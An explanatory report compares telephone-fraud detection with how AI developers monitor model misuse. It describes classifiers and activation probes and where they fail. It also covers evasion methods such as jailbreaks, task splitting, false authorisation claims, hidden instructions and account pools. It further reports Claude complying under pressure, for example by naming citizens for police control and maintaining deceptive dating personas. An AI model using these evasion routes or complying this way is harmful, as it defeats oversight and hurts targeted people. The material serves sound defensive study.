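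The plugins worked independently, so a programmer could add or remove one without affecting the others. AT&T could add a new plugin, fully tested, in as little as 45 minutes.

Some of the best detectors were simply lists of known bad numbers. They may have worked well because a fraudster can change lines more easily than they can change the numbers that make the calls profitable.

The case manager, the software that grouped alerts into cases, also stored analysts' notes from earlier investigations. Analysts picked cases in their own specialty, such as business lines or calling cards. AT&T chose to let analysts sort the cases themselves rather than combine the money at stake, the work required and the chance of a false alarm into a single score. *Self-learning real-time prioritization of telecommunication fraud control actions*, an American patent, instead describes a system in which a predictive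 model assesses the cases produced by each telephone company's own alert rules.

### Were simple parts and human judgement better?

Becker and colleagues concluded that many simple detectors worked better than one complex model, and that software should help experts rather than replace them. They say experienced people discovered most new fraud schemes by noticing something odd in the data. They had also tried more sophisticated methods and found that the improvement didn't justify the extra time and complexity.

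This is useful testimony from people who ran a large system for ten years, but they were judging their own design. They don't name the methods they rejected or report a controlled comparison. In the early years they couldn't have used complex models anyway, because keeping up with the incoming calls took all their effort. They were writing in 2009, before most of today's machine learning methods existed.

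It is also hard to tell from AT&T's records whether analysts recognised fraud better than software did. The analysts' verdicts were the main standard for judging the detectors, so a detector that disagreed with a mistaken analyst would have counted as wrong.

The 45-minute figure is a best case and covers only writing and testing the plugin. If AT&T took three weeks to notice a new scheme, cutting the programming time from a week to 45 minutes would shorten its total response time from 28 days to about 21.

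According to Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC (2021), a more recent system from Bell Canada uses machine learning to flag unusual traffic, and Bell blocks related calls only after a review has verified the fraud. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Bell Canada* reports that the regulator found Bell had blocked more than 1.2 billion calls during a trial "without a false positive".

That result probably depends on what people reported. In an earlier decision, the CRTC (2020) recorded that Bell said it had received no reports of false positives in the first 31 days, when it blocked more than 66 million calls. Someone whose call fails may blame a bad connection and try again later instead of reporting it. If one blocked call in a million was legitimate, Bell would have stopped about 1,200 legitimate calls during the trial and might not have heard about any of them.

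When the regulator made the system permanent, it required Bell to handle complaints about wrongly blocked calls and to report any changes to the software. Bell later added a label that warns customers about suspicious calls that Bell can't block outright (iPhone in Canada, *Bell Launches AI Scam Call Warning Tool for Mobile Users in Canada*, 2025).

### Fraud that moves to a competitor

Becker and colleagues observed that when one company got better at stopping fraud, the fraud tended to move to its competitors. A detector therefore helps the company that buys it more than it helps the industry as a whole.

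Suppose a detector costs an operator $1 million a year and reduces its fraud losses by $3 million, but $2.5 million of that fraud moves to other operators. The operator gains $2 million, but the industry as a whole loses $500,000 because it spent $1 million to prevent only $500,000 of fraud. The other operators then have a stronger reason to buy detectors too, and the industry may benefit once fraudsters can't easily move to another operator.

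AT&T could sometimes prevent this displacement by helping the victim company secure its compromised switchboard, which cut off the fraudster's access to every carrier through it. If AT&T only blocked calls from the switchboard, the fraudster could dial a short prefix to send the next call through another carrier. The company had good reason to cooperate because it was legally liable for the fraudulent calls.

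AT&T published no figures on how much fraud moved. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, found little sign that the collapse of cloning had displaced fraudsters to other kinds of mobile phone fraud. Fraud managers did see criminals returning to subscription fraud, and some cloners may well have switched. But cloning losses had fallen by several times the amount of subscription fraud that operators recorded in 1998, so subscription fraud can't have offset most of that drop unless operators were recording a great deal of it as bad debt.

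Neither finding shows whether AT&T's claim about competitors is true, because fraudsters may only have to dial a different prefix to leave AT&T, but they have to learn a new method if they can't clone phones.

### Sharing records and responsibility

Some defences help other operators more than the one that pays for them. Tom McClure's small carrier had no financial reason to spend $10,000 on equipment to stop $2,000 of fraud. If the equipment would also have saved other operators $15,000 in roaming fraud, the industry would have gained $7,000 from the purchase. To get the small carrier to buy it, the other operators would have had to contribute to the cost or make the carrier pay for fraud on its network.

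Under the payment rules for roaming, the visited operator earned money from a cloned phone's calls, so it had little reason to hurry to send the records that would reveal the fraud.

The technology for faster exchange was available by 1996, when RCR Wireless described RoamEx, a service that sent the home operator a record as soon as a roaming call ended. Operators that used it could also consult and add to a shared database called FraudNet. But a service like this helps only when both networks are connected to it. In 2008, GSMA was still trying to get its members to adopt its four-hour standard.

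GSMA's new standard also made the visited operator liable for any fraud on calls for which it missed the four-hour limit, according to Bergen Henegouwen in *SECURITY*. Bergen Henegouwen, whose employer Syniverse sold systems that met the standard, forecast before the adoption deadline that it would reduce roaming fraud by up to 90%. GSMA's *IDS B2B Interfaces* still lists the four-hour exchange among its standards, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much fraud it prevented.

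### Closing the price gap

Pakistan and Bangladesh repeatedly changed the price gap that makes SIM boxes profitable, and those changes provide some of the best evidence on any response to telephone fraud.

In 2012 Pakistan's long-distance operators formed a consortium that sent all incoming international calls through a single gateway and charged 8.8 cents a minute. The Competition Commission of Pakistan had considered whether the plan would curb "grey traffic" (calls delivered through illegal routes such as SIM boxes) and noted that the rate was expected to rise to this level. A Pakistani minister later told Dawn that legal incoming calls fell from roughly 2 billion minutes to 400 million while grey traffic grew.

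Business Recorder's *Reasons behind grey trafficking decline spelled out* (2015) reports that the authorities carried out 188 raids in 2014–15, arresting 164 people and seizing 706 gateways. Officials said legal traffic still stayed at around 450 million minutes a month while the high rate lasted. In February 2015 the Supreme Court cleared the way for removing that rate, and by June legal traffic had passed 1.1 billion minutes.

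Legal traffic fell when the price rose and recovered when the price dropped, which is stronger evidence than a single change would be. But legal traffic measures fraud only indirectly, because people also make more calls when calls are cheaper. Officials thought about 500 million minutes a month had moved to internet services such as Skype and Viber and might never return.

Bangladesh cut its minimum rate from 3 cents to 1.5 cents in September 2014. Islam (2015), in *Cut rates for int'l incoming call terminations renewed*, reports that legal traffic rose from about 50 million minutes to 110 million. Islam gives these as monthly figures, but other reports give similar numbers per day, and only daily figures fit the revenue. The government also changed how the companies and the state split that revenue. The table applies the old and new shares to the daily traffic.

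| Recipient | Daily income at 3 cents | Daily income at 1.5 cents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | $776,000 | $660,000 | −15% |
| International gateways | $199,000 | $330,000 | +66% |
| Interconnection exchanges | $225,000 | $289,000 | +28% |
| Operators completing the calls | $300,000 | $371,000 | +24% |
| **Total** | **$1,500,000** | **$1,650,000** | **+10%** |

The cheaper rate therefore brought in more money overall, but the state lost revenue because it had also cut its share from 51.75% to 40%. Customs Today (2014) reported early state losses of $22.43 million in two and a half months. These were larger than the table suggests, perhaps because legal traffic took time to grow.

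A year later, seven gateway companies raised the rate to 2 cents but kept paying everyone else as if it were still 1.5. The Daily Star's *Govt counts losses as IGW cartel rigs call prices* reports that legal traffic fell from 105 million minutes a day to 93 million, which an official blamed on illegal calls. The gateways could profit from the higher rate even if it encouraged fraud, since the extra half cent on 93 million minutes was worth $465,000 a day to them.

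In 2018 the rate rose again, to 2.5 cents. The regulator blocked more than 100,000 SIM cards and seized large amounts of equipment, but legal traffic didn't recover, according to The Daily Star's *Int'l incoming calls lowest in nine years*. The Financial Express' *Drastic fall in legal overseas incoming calls in last 3 years* reports an overall fall from about 120 million minutes a day to 32 million. Internet calling probably accounts for much of the decline, so the price rises can't explain all of it.

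Lower rates don't always attract enough extra calls to make up for the lost income. When Bangladesh later cut the minimum from 1.75 cents to 0.6, operators needed nearly three times as many calls to earn the same amount. Their trade association estimated that income would fall by 58.7% even if traffic grew by 20%, according to the SAMENA Council. The Nigerian Communications Commission notes that governments and operators tend to prefer high rates because incoming calls bring in hard currency. This preference helps keep SIM boxes profitable.

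### Registration, contracts and arrests

Governments have also tried to stop criminals from getting anonymous SIM cards by making customers register them. GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) found no evidence that this reduced crime. GSMA represents the operators that would have to do the registering, but some governments have had doubts too. Britain and New Zealand considered and rejected the policy, and Mexico repealed it three years after introducing it in 2009.

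Registration can create a market for other people's identities. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* says that Pakistan's rules led to more identity fraud and a black market in unregistered cards.

Mexico tried again in 2026 to fight extortion, fraud and kidnapping. By mid-May, customers had linked only a third of the country's 144.6 million active lines to an identity, according to El Punto Crítico's *Alertan que registro telefónico con CURP elevaría robo de identidad* (2026). In August, Medina's *Desactivan 4.9 millones de líneas de telefonía móvil en México* (2026) reported that operators had deactivated 4.9 million lines. Ten days later, El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to reactivate about 2.6 million, and that customers were having trouble with the registration websites.

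Many of these lines presumably belonged to honest people who had missed the deadline or couldn't complete the process. By 5 December customers had registered 107.8 million lines, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). This figure measures compliance, and it is too early to know the effect on crime.

Operators can act against SIM boxes without a new law by banning them in their contracts. GSMA recommends this because an operator can then disconnect a box for breaking the contract. It also suggests excluding unauthorised boxes from special discounts, which would narrow the price gap. Operators will sometimes disconnect the wrong customer, so GSMA advises them to set up a way to compensate people for the damage. It gives no figures on how often such mistakes happen.

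Regulators can also make operators share the cost of fraud. Bangladesh's regulator fined Grameenphone 10,000 taka for each of 184 SIM cards used to deliver illegal calls, according to *BTRC fines GP over illegal VoIP SIM use* in The Financial Express. A fine per card gives the operator a reason to find the cards before the regulator does, though it may also encourage the operator to disconnect cards too hastily.

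The effect of prosecution is harder to judge. Arrests for mobile phone fraud in Los Angeles rose from 500 in 1994 to about 1,800 in 1995, and a spokeswoman for the operator AirTouch put the conviction rate at 90%. National fraud losses also rose that year, so the increase in arrests could have reflected better policing, more crime or both.

*Cellular Telephone Cloning* (Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues, 2000) examined 47 federal cases for the US Sentencing Commission and found a median prison sentence of 15 months. Most of the offenders made or distributed cloned phones, so a single arrest could stop calls by more than one person. In 137 investigations from 1996 to 1998, each case involved an average of 894 stolen identities, of which criminals had used only 155. Seizing the rest may have prevented further fraud, but nobody knows how many the criminals would have used.

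In April 1998, Congress made cloning easier to prosecute by removing the need to prove that someone with cloning equipment intended to defraud. Authentication and radio fingerprinting were already reducing cloning by then, so the law can explain little of the decline.

### How much fraud to accept

In 1999 McClure told Gregson that the industry had "successfully eliminated cloning fraud". McClure meant that products existed to stop it and that each carrier could decide whether to buy them. The remaining losses appear to have resulted from many separate business decisions, since there seems to be no published target for an acceptable level of fraud.

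An operator could make such a decision because most of the money lost was its own. It didn't charge customers for cloned calls, and it could compare the expected loss with the cost of prevention. Biderman and colleagues cite an industry average of $760 lost per cloned identity. At $5 per false alarm, the figure from the New York cloning tests, an operator could afford 152 false alarms for each clone it caught if catching the clone saved the whole $760. If half of that loss was the price of calls that nobody would have bought, it could afford only 76.

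The type of loss mattered as much as the amount. An operator could reasonably tolerate more stolen local calls than stolen international ones, even if their retail value was the same, because it had to pay foreign operators for the international ones.

These calculations left out harm to other people. An operator that counted only its own losses had no reason to spend more to stop a drug dealer's cheap local calls than to stop a teenager's. Clarke and colleagues point out that criminals stole phones to clone them, and that cloned phones helped drug dealers and organised crime. Biderman and colleagues found no clear link between the cloned phones and other crimes in their 47 cases. But they looked only at people convicted under the law that covers cloning, so they would have missed a drug dealer whom prosecutors charged only with dealing drugs.

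## How AI developers monitor for misuse

Telephone companies had to detect fraud from billing records, without knowing what callers said. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has the full text of each conversation and can stop a reply partway through. But the text often doesn't show whether a use is harmful. A security engineer testing a company's server and a criminal breaking into it may type the same request.

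AI developers therefore combine several checks. The table lists the main ones in late 2026.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | The conversation so far | While answering | False claims of permission, and prompts written to get round its training |
| Text classifiers | Requests, replies or both | Before or during the reply | Harm spread over many requests |
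| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Throughout the request and reply | Kinds of input absent from the probe's training |
| Conversation review | A whole conversation, or extracts from it | During a long task or afterwards | Harm split between conversations |
| Account investigation | Many conversations and the account's details | Usually afterwards | Account pools |
| Identity checks | Who the customer is | Before access | Later misuse by an approved customer |

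### The model's own refusals

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which needs no extra software. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that this training isn't yet robust enough to rely on alone. The training's main weakness is "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic model without further protection refused only 14% of jailbreaks that sought chemical-weapons information.

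A model also can't verify what users say about themselves. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model does. Lingo Telecom made a similar mistake when it took its customer's word and signed the fake Biden calls.

### Classifiers on requests and replies

The next layer is a classifier, usually a separate model that scores the conversation for harm and can block it. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone purify restricted ones. Another AI model wrote harmful and harmless examples based on the list, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples and on translations and rewordings of them. A telephone company could wait weeks for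 labels on a new kind of fraud, whereas a developer using this method can add a rule and generate labelled examples immediately, although they cover only what the developer thought to describe.

The 2025 version used two classifiers, one for the request and one for the reply. The second updated its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop a reply partway through. On real traffic, the pair raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

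When separate classifiers check requests and replies, a reply full of code names can look harmless because the classifier checking it never reads the request in which the user set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. Red-teamers, people offered rewards to attack the system, found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the old pair of classifiers, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

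A developer must also decide which uses to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four groups. It intends its classifiers to block clearly dangerous uses, such as ransomware, and to allow ordinary defence, such as installing patches. They also block professional attack work, such as penetration testing, until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to legitimate users. The last group includes scanning public systems, which Anthropic considers fairly low-risk but often blocks anyway as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests.

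What the classifiers should block depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only the software flaws that other widely available models can find. As those models improve, some requests that the classifiers were right to block will become acceptable, so the classifiers' error rate could rise even if neither they nor the users change.

Classifiers can also be awkward to revise. Some developers give a general-purpose model written instructions, which are easy to change. Training a specialised classifier usually makes it more accurate, but Martin and Roger (2026) found in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that it may follow its training instead of its instructions. A model trained to recognise requests for cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation. When the researchers asked it whether the user was French,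 it still answered yes for harmful cyber requests. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both faults.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. An activation probe looks for patterns in them that accompany harmful requests or replies. In the simplest kind, a linear probe,

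score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds a learned weight for each one, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The term *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already calculates. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small text classifier.

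Anthropic's 2026 system applies a probe to every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. For these exchanges,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

with both scores taken before the conversion by σ. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in a "shadow deployment" that scored exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The safeguards needed 3.5% as much computing as the earlier pair of classifiers.

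Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own measurements show a smaller improvement. They measured a rate of 0.073% for the earlier design and 0.038% for the expensive classifier that reads requests and replies together. The final system's clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

The final system also held up well against red-teamers, who spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the rate they found serious weaknesses in the expensive classifier, they would have found between one and two in the final system, so the result doesn't show that the final system is stronger.

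Fable 5's safeguards have the same two stages, according to SC Media. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when the safeguards detect cybersecurity use, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, takes over. A false alarm therefore disrupts a legitimate user's work less than a refusal would. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks only the topic, such as whether the conversation concerns biology.

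### A probe for cyber misuse

In November 2026 the company Reflection AI described a probe for its Beam model. Beam can work as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps and using tools such as a command line. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that the probe carries a running memory from token to token, so its score also reflects earlier tokens.

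The researchers had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The language model then labelled the chunks by working through a series of questions about the company's cyber policy. This produced more than a million labelled chunks for training.

The probe was compared with a text monitor, the general-purpose model Kimi K3, which scored one chunk at a time. Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The table shows how both performed on new data.

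| Share flagged at the 5% setting | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's large lead over the text monitor on chunks almost disappears for whole conversations, because one flagged chunk is enough to flag a conversation. But at a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 80.2% of the harmful conversations and the text monitor caught 64.9%. The lead on chunks matters most to a developer that wants to stop one harmful step and let the rest of the work continue.

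The probe had one advantage in this comparison because it learned from the same labelling process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. Some of the labels may also be wrong. When the researchers looked at chunks labelled harmless that the probe had flagged within harmful conversations, many appeared harmful.

Timing is another limitation. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe first alerted only after the first harmful chunk, and in 168 it never alerted.

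### Five per cent of a large number

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that catches about 940 of the harmful conversations but also flags 5% of the harmless ones would raise about 500,000 false alarms a day. If each alert took two minutes to review, the company would need about 2,000 full-time reviewers.

The validation set was deliberately difficult, so there would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, about 56,000 a day at the rate for ordinary coding sessions. The stricter setting flagged only 0.09% of those sessions, which would mean about 9,000 false alarms a day, but it would catch only about 800 of the harmful conversations. A 5% rate is much easier to accept in a first stage, where an alert leads to another automatic check, as in Anthropic's system.

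The results also depended on where the conversations came from. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations in the researchers' synthetic data but 6.9% of harmless conversations from actual deployment.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, but only 0.56% would have succeeded without raising an alert if the probe had been running, a fall of 93%. The result is less reassuring when counted by harmful goal, because the agent had achieved 77 of its 88 goals, and for 16 of those at least one successful attack went undetected. A real user could abandon the methods that failed and keep using one that worked.

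The recorded attacks also weren't adapted to the probe, because the agent never learned which of its attempts the probe would have flagged. A test on fixed data measures how well a monitor handles attacks that users have already thought of. Once a monitor starts blocking requests, each block gives the user a clue about what to change, much as a blocked line helped fraudsters find a usage limit.

### When live traffic differs from the training data

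A probe can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for cyberattacks in short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on these and other kinds of input. The table shows the share of attacks missed by a simple probe, by the improved probe they selected, and by a text classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Kind of attack | Simple probe | Improved probe | Text classifier |
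|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 900 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 has a weight of only 0.1% in the average. The improved probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result.

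Using the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a false alarm. One variant flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, while the improved probe flagged 1.2%. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Here too, combining the methods produced a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The improved probe handled the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to the text classifier. Google used these findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

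### What a monitor should read and remember

Harm can also build up over a conversation through steps that each look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations with agents. In some, the user split a harmful task into three to 13 requests. In others, an outsider hid a harmful instruction in something the agent read, such as an email.

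The researchers recorded whether a monitor raised any alert and whether its first alert was timely, meaning it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. In one example, the agent sends a phishing email around message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68, so a first alert at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

The results below are for monitors based on Google's Gemma 4 model, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

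| What the monitor read and judged | Split tasks: any alert | Split tasks: timely alert | Hidden instructions: any alert | Hidden instructions: timely alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, judging the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks' purpose | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
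| Selected quotations from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Memory clearly helps a monitor catch split tasks, but selected quotations worked about as well as the full conversation. For hidden instructions, what the monitor judges matters more than how much it remembers. The user's own requests are innocent, and a monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks couldn't tell these conversations from harmless ones. Even at its strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of harmless conversations.

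Nearly all the mistimed alerts on split tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps. The monitor whose alerts were timely only 17% of the time often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. A developer might welcome a warning at that point, so the low score partly reflects how the researchers defined "timely".

With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but somebody investigating the account might still want to know that the user had tried to misuse the agent.

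In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, one AI model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, so real conversations may be harder to judge. They also caution that good results on the benchmark don't show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate adversary.

Some monitoring systems summarise conversations before review. Martin and Roger warn that a summary may leave out the harmful action, in which case even a perfect reviewer would miss it.

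### Accounts and identities

A conversation monitor cannot connect steps that a user spreads over separate conversations. To connect them, the developer has to review the whole account, including its earlier alerts, much as AT&T's analysts examined groups of alerts about the same telephone number. This review usually happens after the model has answered, so it can prevent the next harmful act more easily than the first.

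Developers have published much less about this layer. Anthropic lists "offline monitoring" among Fable 5's safeguards but gives no figures for it. Kramár and colleagues present their probes as a supplement to measures aimed at users but don't test how well the two work together.

Identity checks can resolve some cases where the text of a request doesn't show whether it is misuse. If a developer knows that a customer defends important software, it can allow requests that it would block from a stranger. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. SC Media reported in June that 150 more organisations would join.

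Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 has some of the blocks removed and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic applies less strict controls to Sonnet 5, which is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and has safeguards similar to those on older Opus models.

Vetting establishes who the customer is, but, as with a truthful call signature, that doesn't rule out misuse. An employee could abuse the access, or an outsider could steal it. Vetting also excludes legitimate security researchers who don't belong to an approved organisation.

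### Which performance figures are public

Anthropic has published the share of real traffic that its 2026 system would have refused, the amount of computation the system uses, and its red-team results. Reflection AI has published detection and false-alarm rates on test data, some of it from deployment. Google has published error rates on its test sets, but its paper on the Gemini probes includes none for the version in use.

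Anthropic describes the kinds of harmless requests that Fable 5's safety margin may block, but not how many it blocks. No one appears to have published figures on how often account investigations reach the right verdict, or on how quickly a deployed monitor loses accuracy if it isn't updated.

The most important missing figure is recall on live traffic, which nobody can work out from the refusal rate. Suppose 400 of the 500 refusals per million exchanges in Anthropic's trial were correct. The system then caught 80% of harmful exchanges if there were 500 of them per million, but only 8% if there were 5,000.

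## How people who misuse AI models respond to monitoring

Most public evidence on how abusers respond to monitoring comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe accounts they have banned. One such report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the people it describes returned after a ban. Others split their work across many accounts, gave false reasons for it, or took refused requests to another company's model.

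### Only the misuse that developers caught

These reports can't include misuse that nobody noticed, so they probably overrepresent careless users, just as test calls tend to find the SIM cards that fraudsters use most crudely. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable or new, so they don't show how common each response is.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

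In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose half of all abusive users were medium risk or higher throughout the year. If Anthropic caught 10% of them and 20% of the low-risk users in the first six months, a third of the accounts it banned would be medium risk or higher. If it caught 25% of the riskier group and still 20% of the others in the next six months, that share would be 56%, even though the mix of users hadn't changed.

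### Returning after a ban

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform hid its users' locations and relied on a service that kept no record of their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

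The platform could already send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. After the ban, the developers changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers described the change as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists meant harm. It was still banning related accounts when it published the case in September.

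OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported banning a new set of the operation's accounts. The operators had produced far fewer of the images that distinguished their earlier work. They had ChatGPT write video scripts and asked it for prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. The French agency VIGINUM noticed that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings, so the operators may have been responding to the publicity as well as to the ban.

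A developer may not recognise someone another developer has banned. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a returning user of its own, Anthropic found a Kenyan user who was ordering political tweets in batches of 50. OpenAI used a report by Anthropic to link an operation on Claude to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before.

### Splitting the work and disguising its purpose

Some users give each account only a small part of the job. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a campaign known as ScopeCreep, in which Russian-speaking malware developers used temporary email addresses to open ChatGPT accounts for one-off sessions and made small improvements to their code in those sessions. OpenAI also banned a Korean-language group that seemed to give each account its own technical task.

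A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for rural voters. A program requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories is about 100 batches, or an average of three to four per account. Each account was used lightly, but the requests had a fixed format that investigators could look for across accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detectors for the operation's pattern of behaviour because it expected the propagandist to return.

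Splitting a task can also make a model less likely to refuse. An Iranian user with free accounts in 16 separate organisations built phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. Monitors that follow one conversation at a time, like those Pramod and colleagues tested, couldn't have connected these sessions.

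A group in Yemen split its work in the same way while developing guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group later test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why. Anthropic discovered the work through an internal investigation and banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

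Other users changed how they described the work. A user in China drafting a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to represent an American defence manufacturer. A user running an election-manipulation service in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified a document as political defamation. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

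An app studio in China had little need to disguise its misuse of Claude, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people who believed the profiles were human. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few exchanges, Claude's reasoning noted the harm, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models it had used.

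### Stolen keys

An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, and the customer is billed for that use. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month to attack political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with the key owners' requests. In another case, attackers spent about three weeks using a key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations.

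Using a customer's stolen key closely resembles superimposition fraud. The owner's normal requests continue, but the developer also charges the owner for the attacker's requests and records them under the owner's account. As with a cloned phone, a change in the account's behaviour may be the best clue. Anthropic says that attackers stole the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

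### Distillation through account pools

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. When a competitor collects the outputs through fraudulent accounts, distillation is the closest parallel in AI to a SIM box. The competitor uses the accounts, as a fraudster uses the cards in a SIM box, to obtain an ordinary service and put it to a prohibited and much more valuable use. Few of the individual requests look harmful, and the competitor can replace any account that the developer bans.

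In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

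Anthropic identified the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and technical data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. A prompt that asks for careful data analysis is harmless by itself, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

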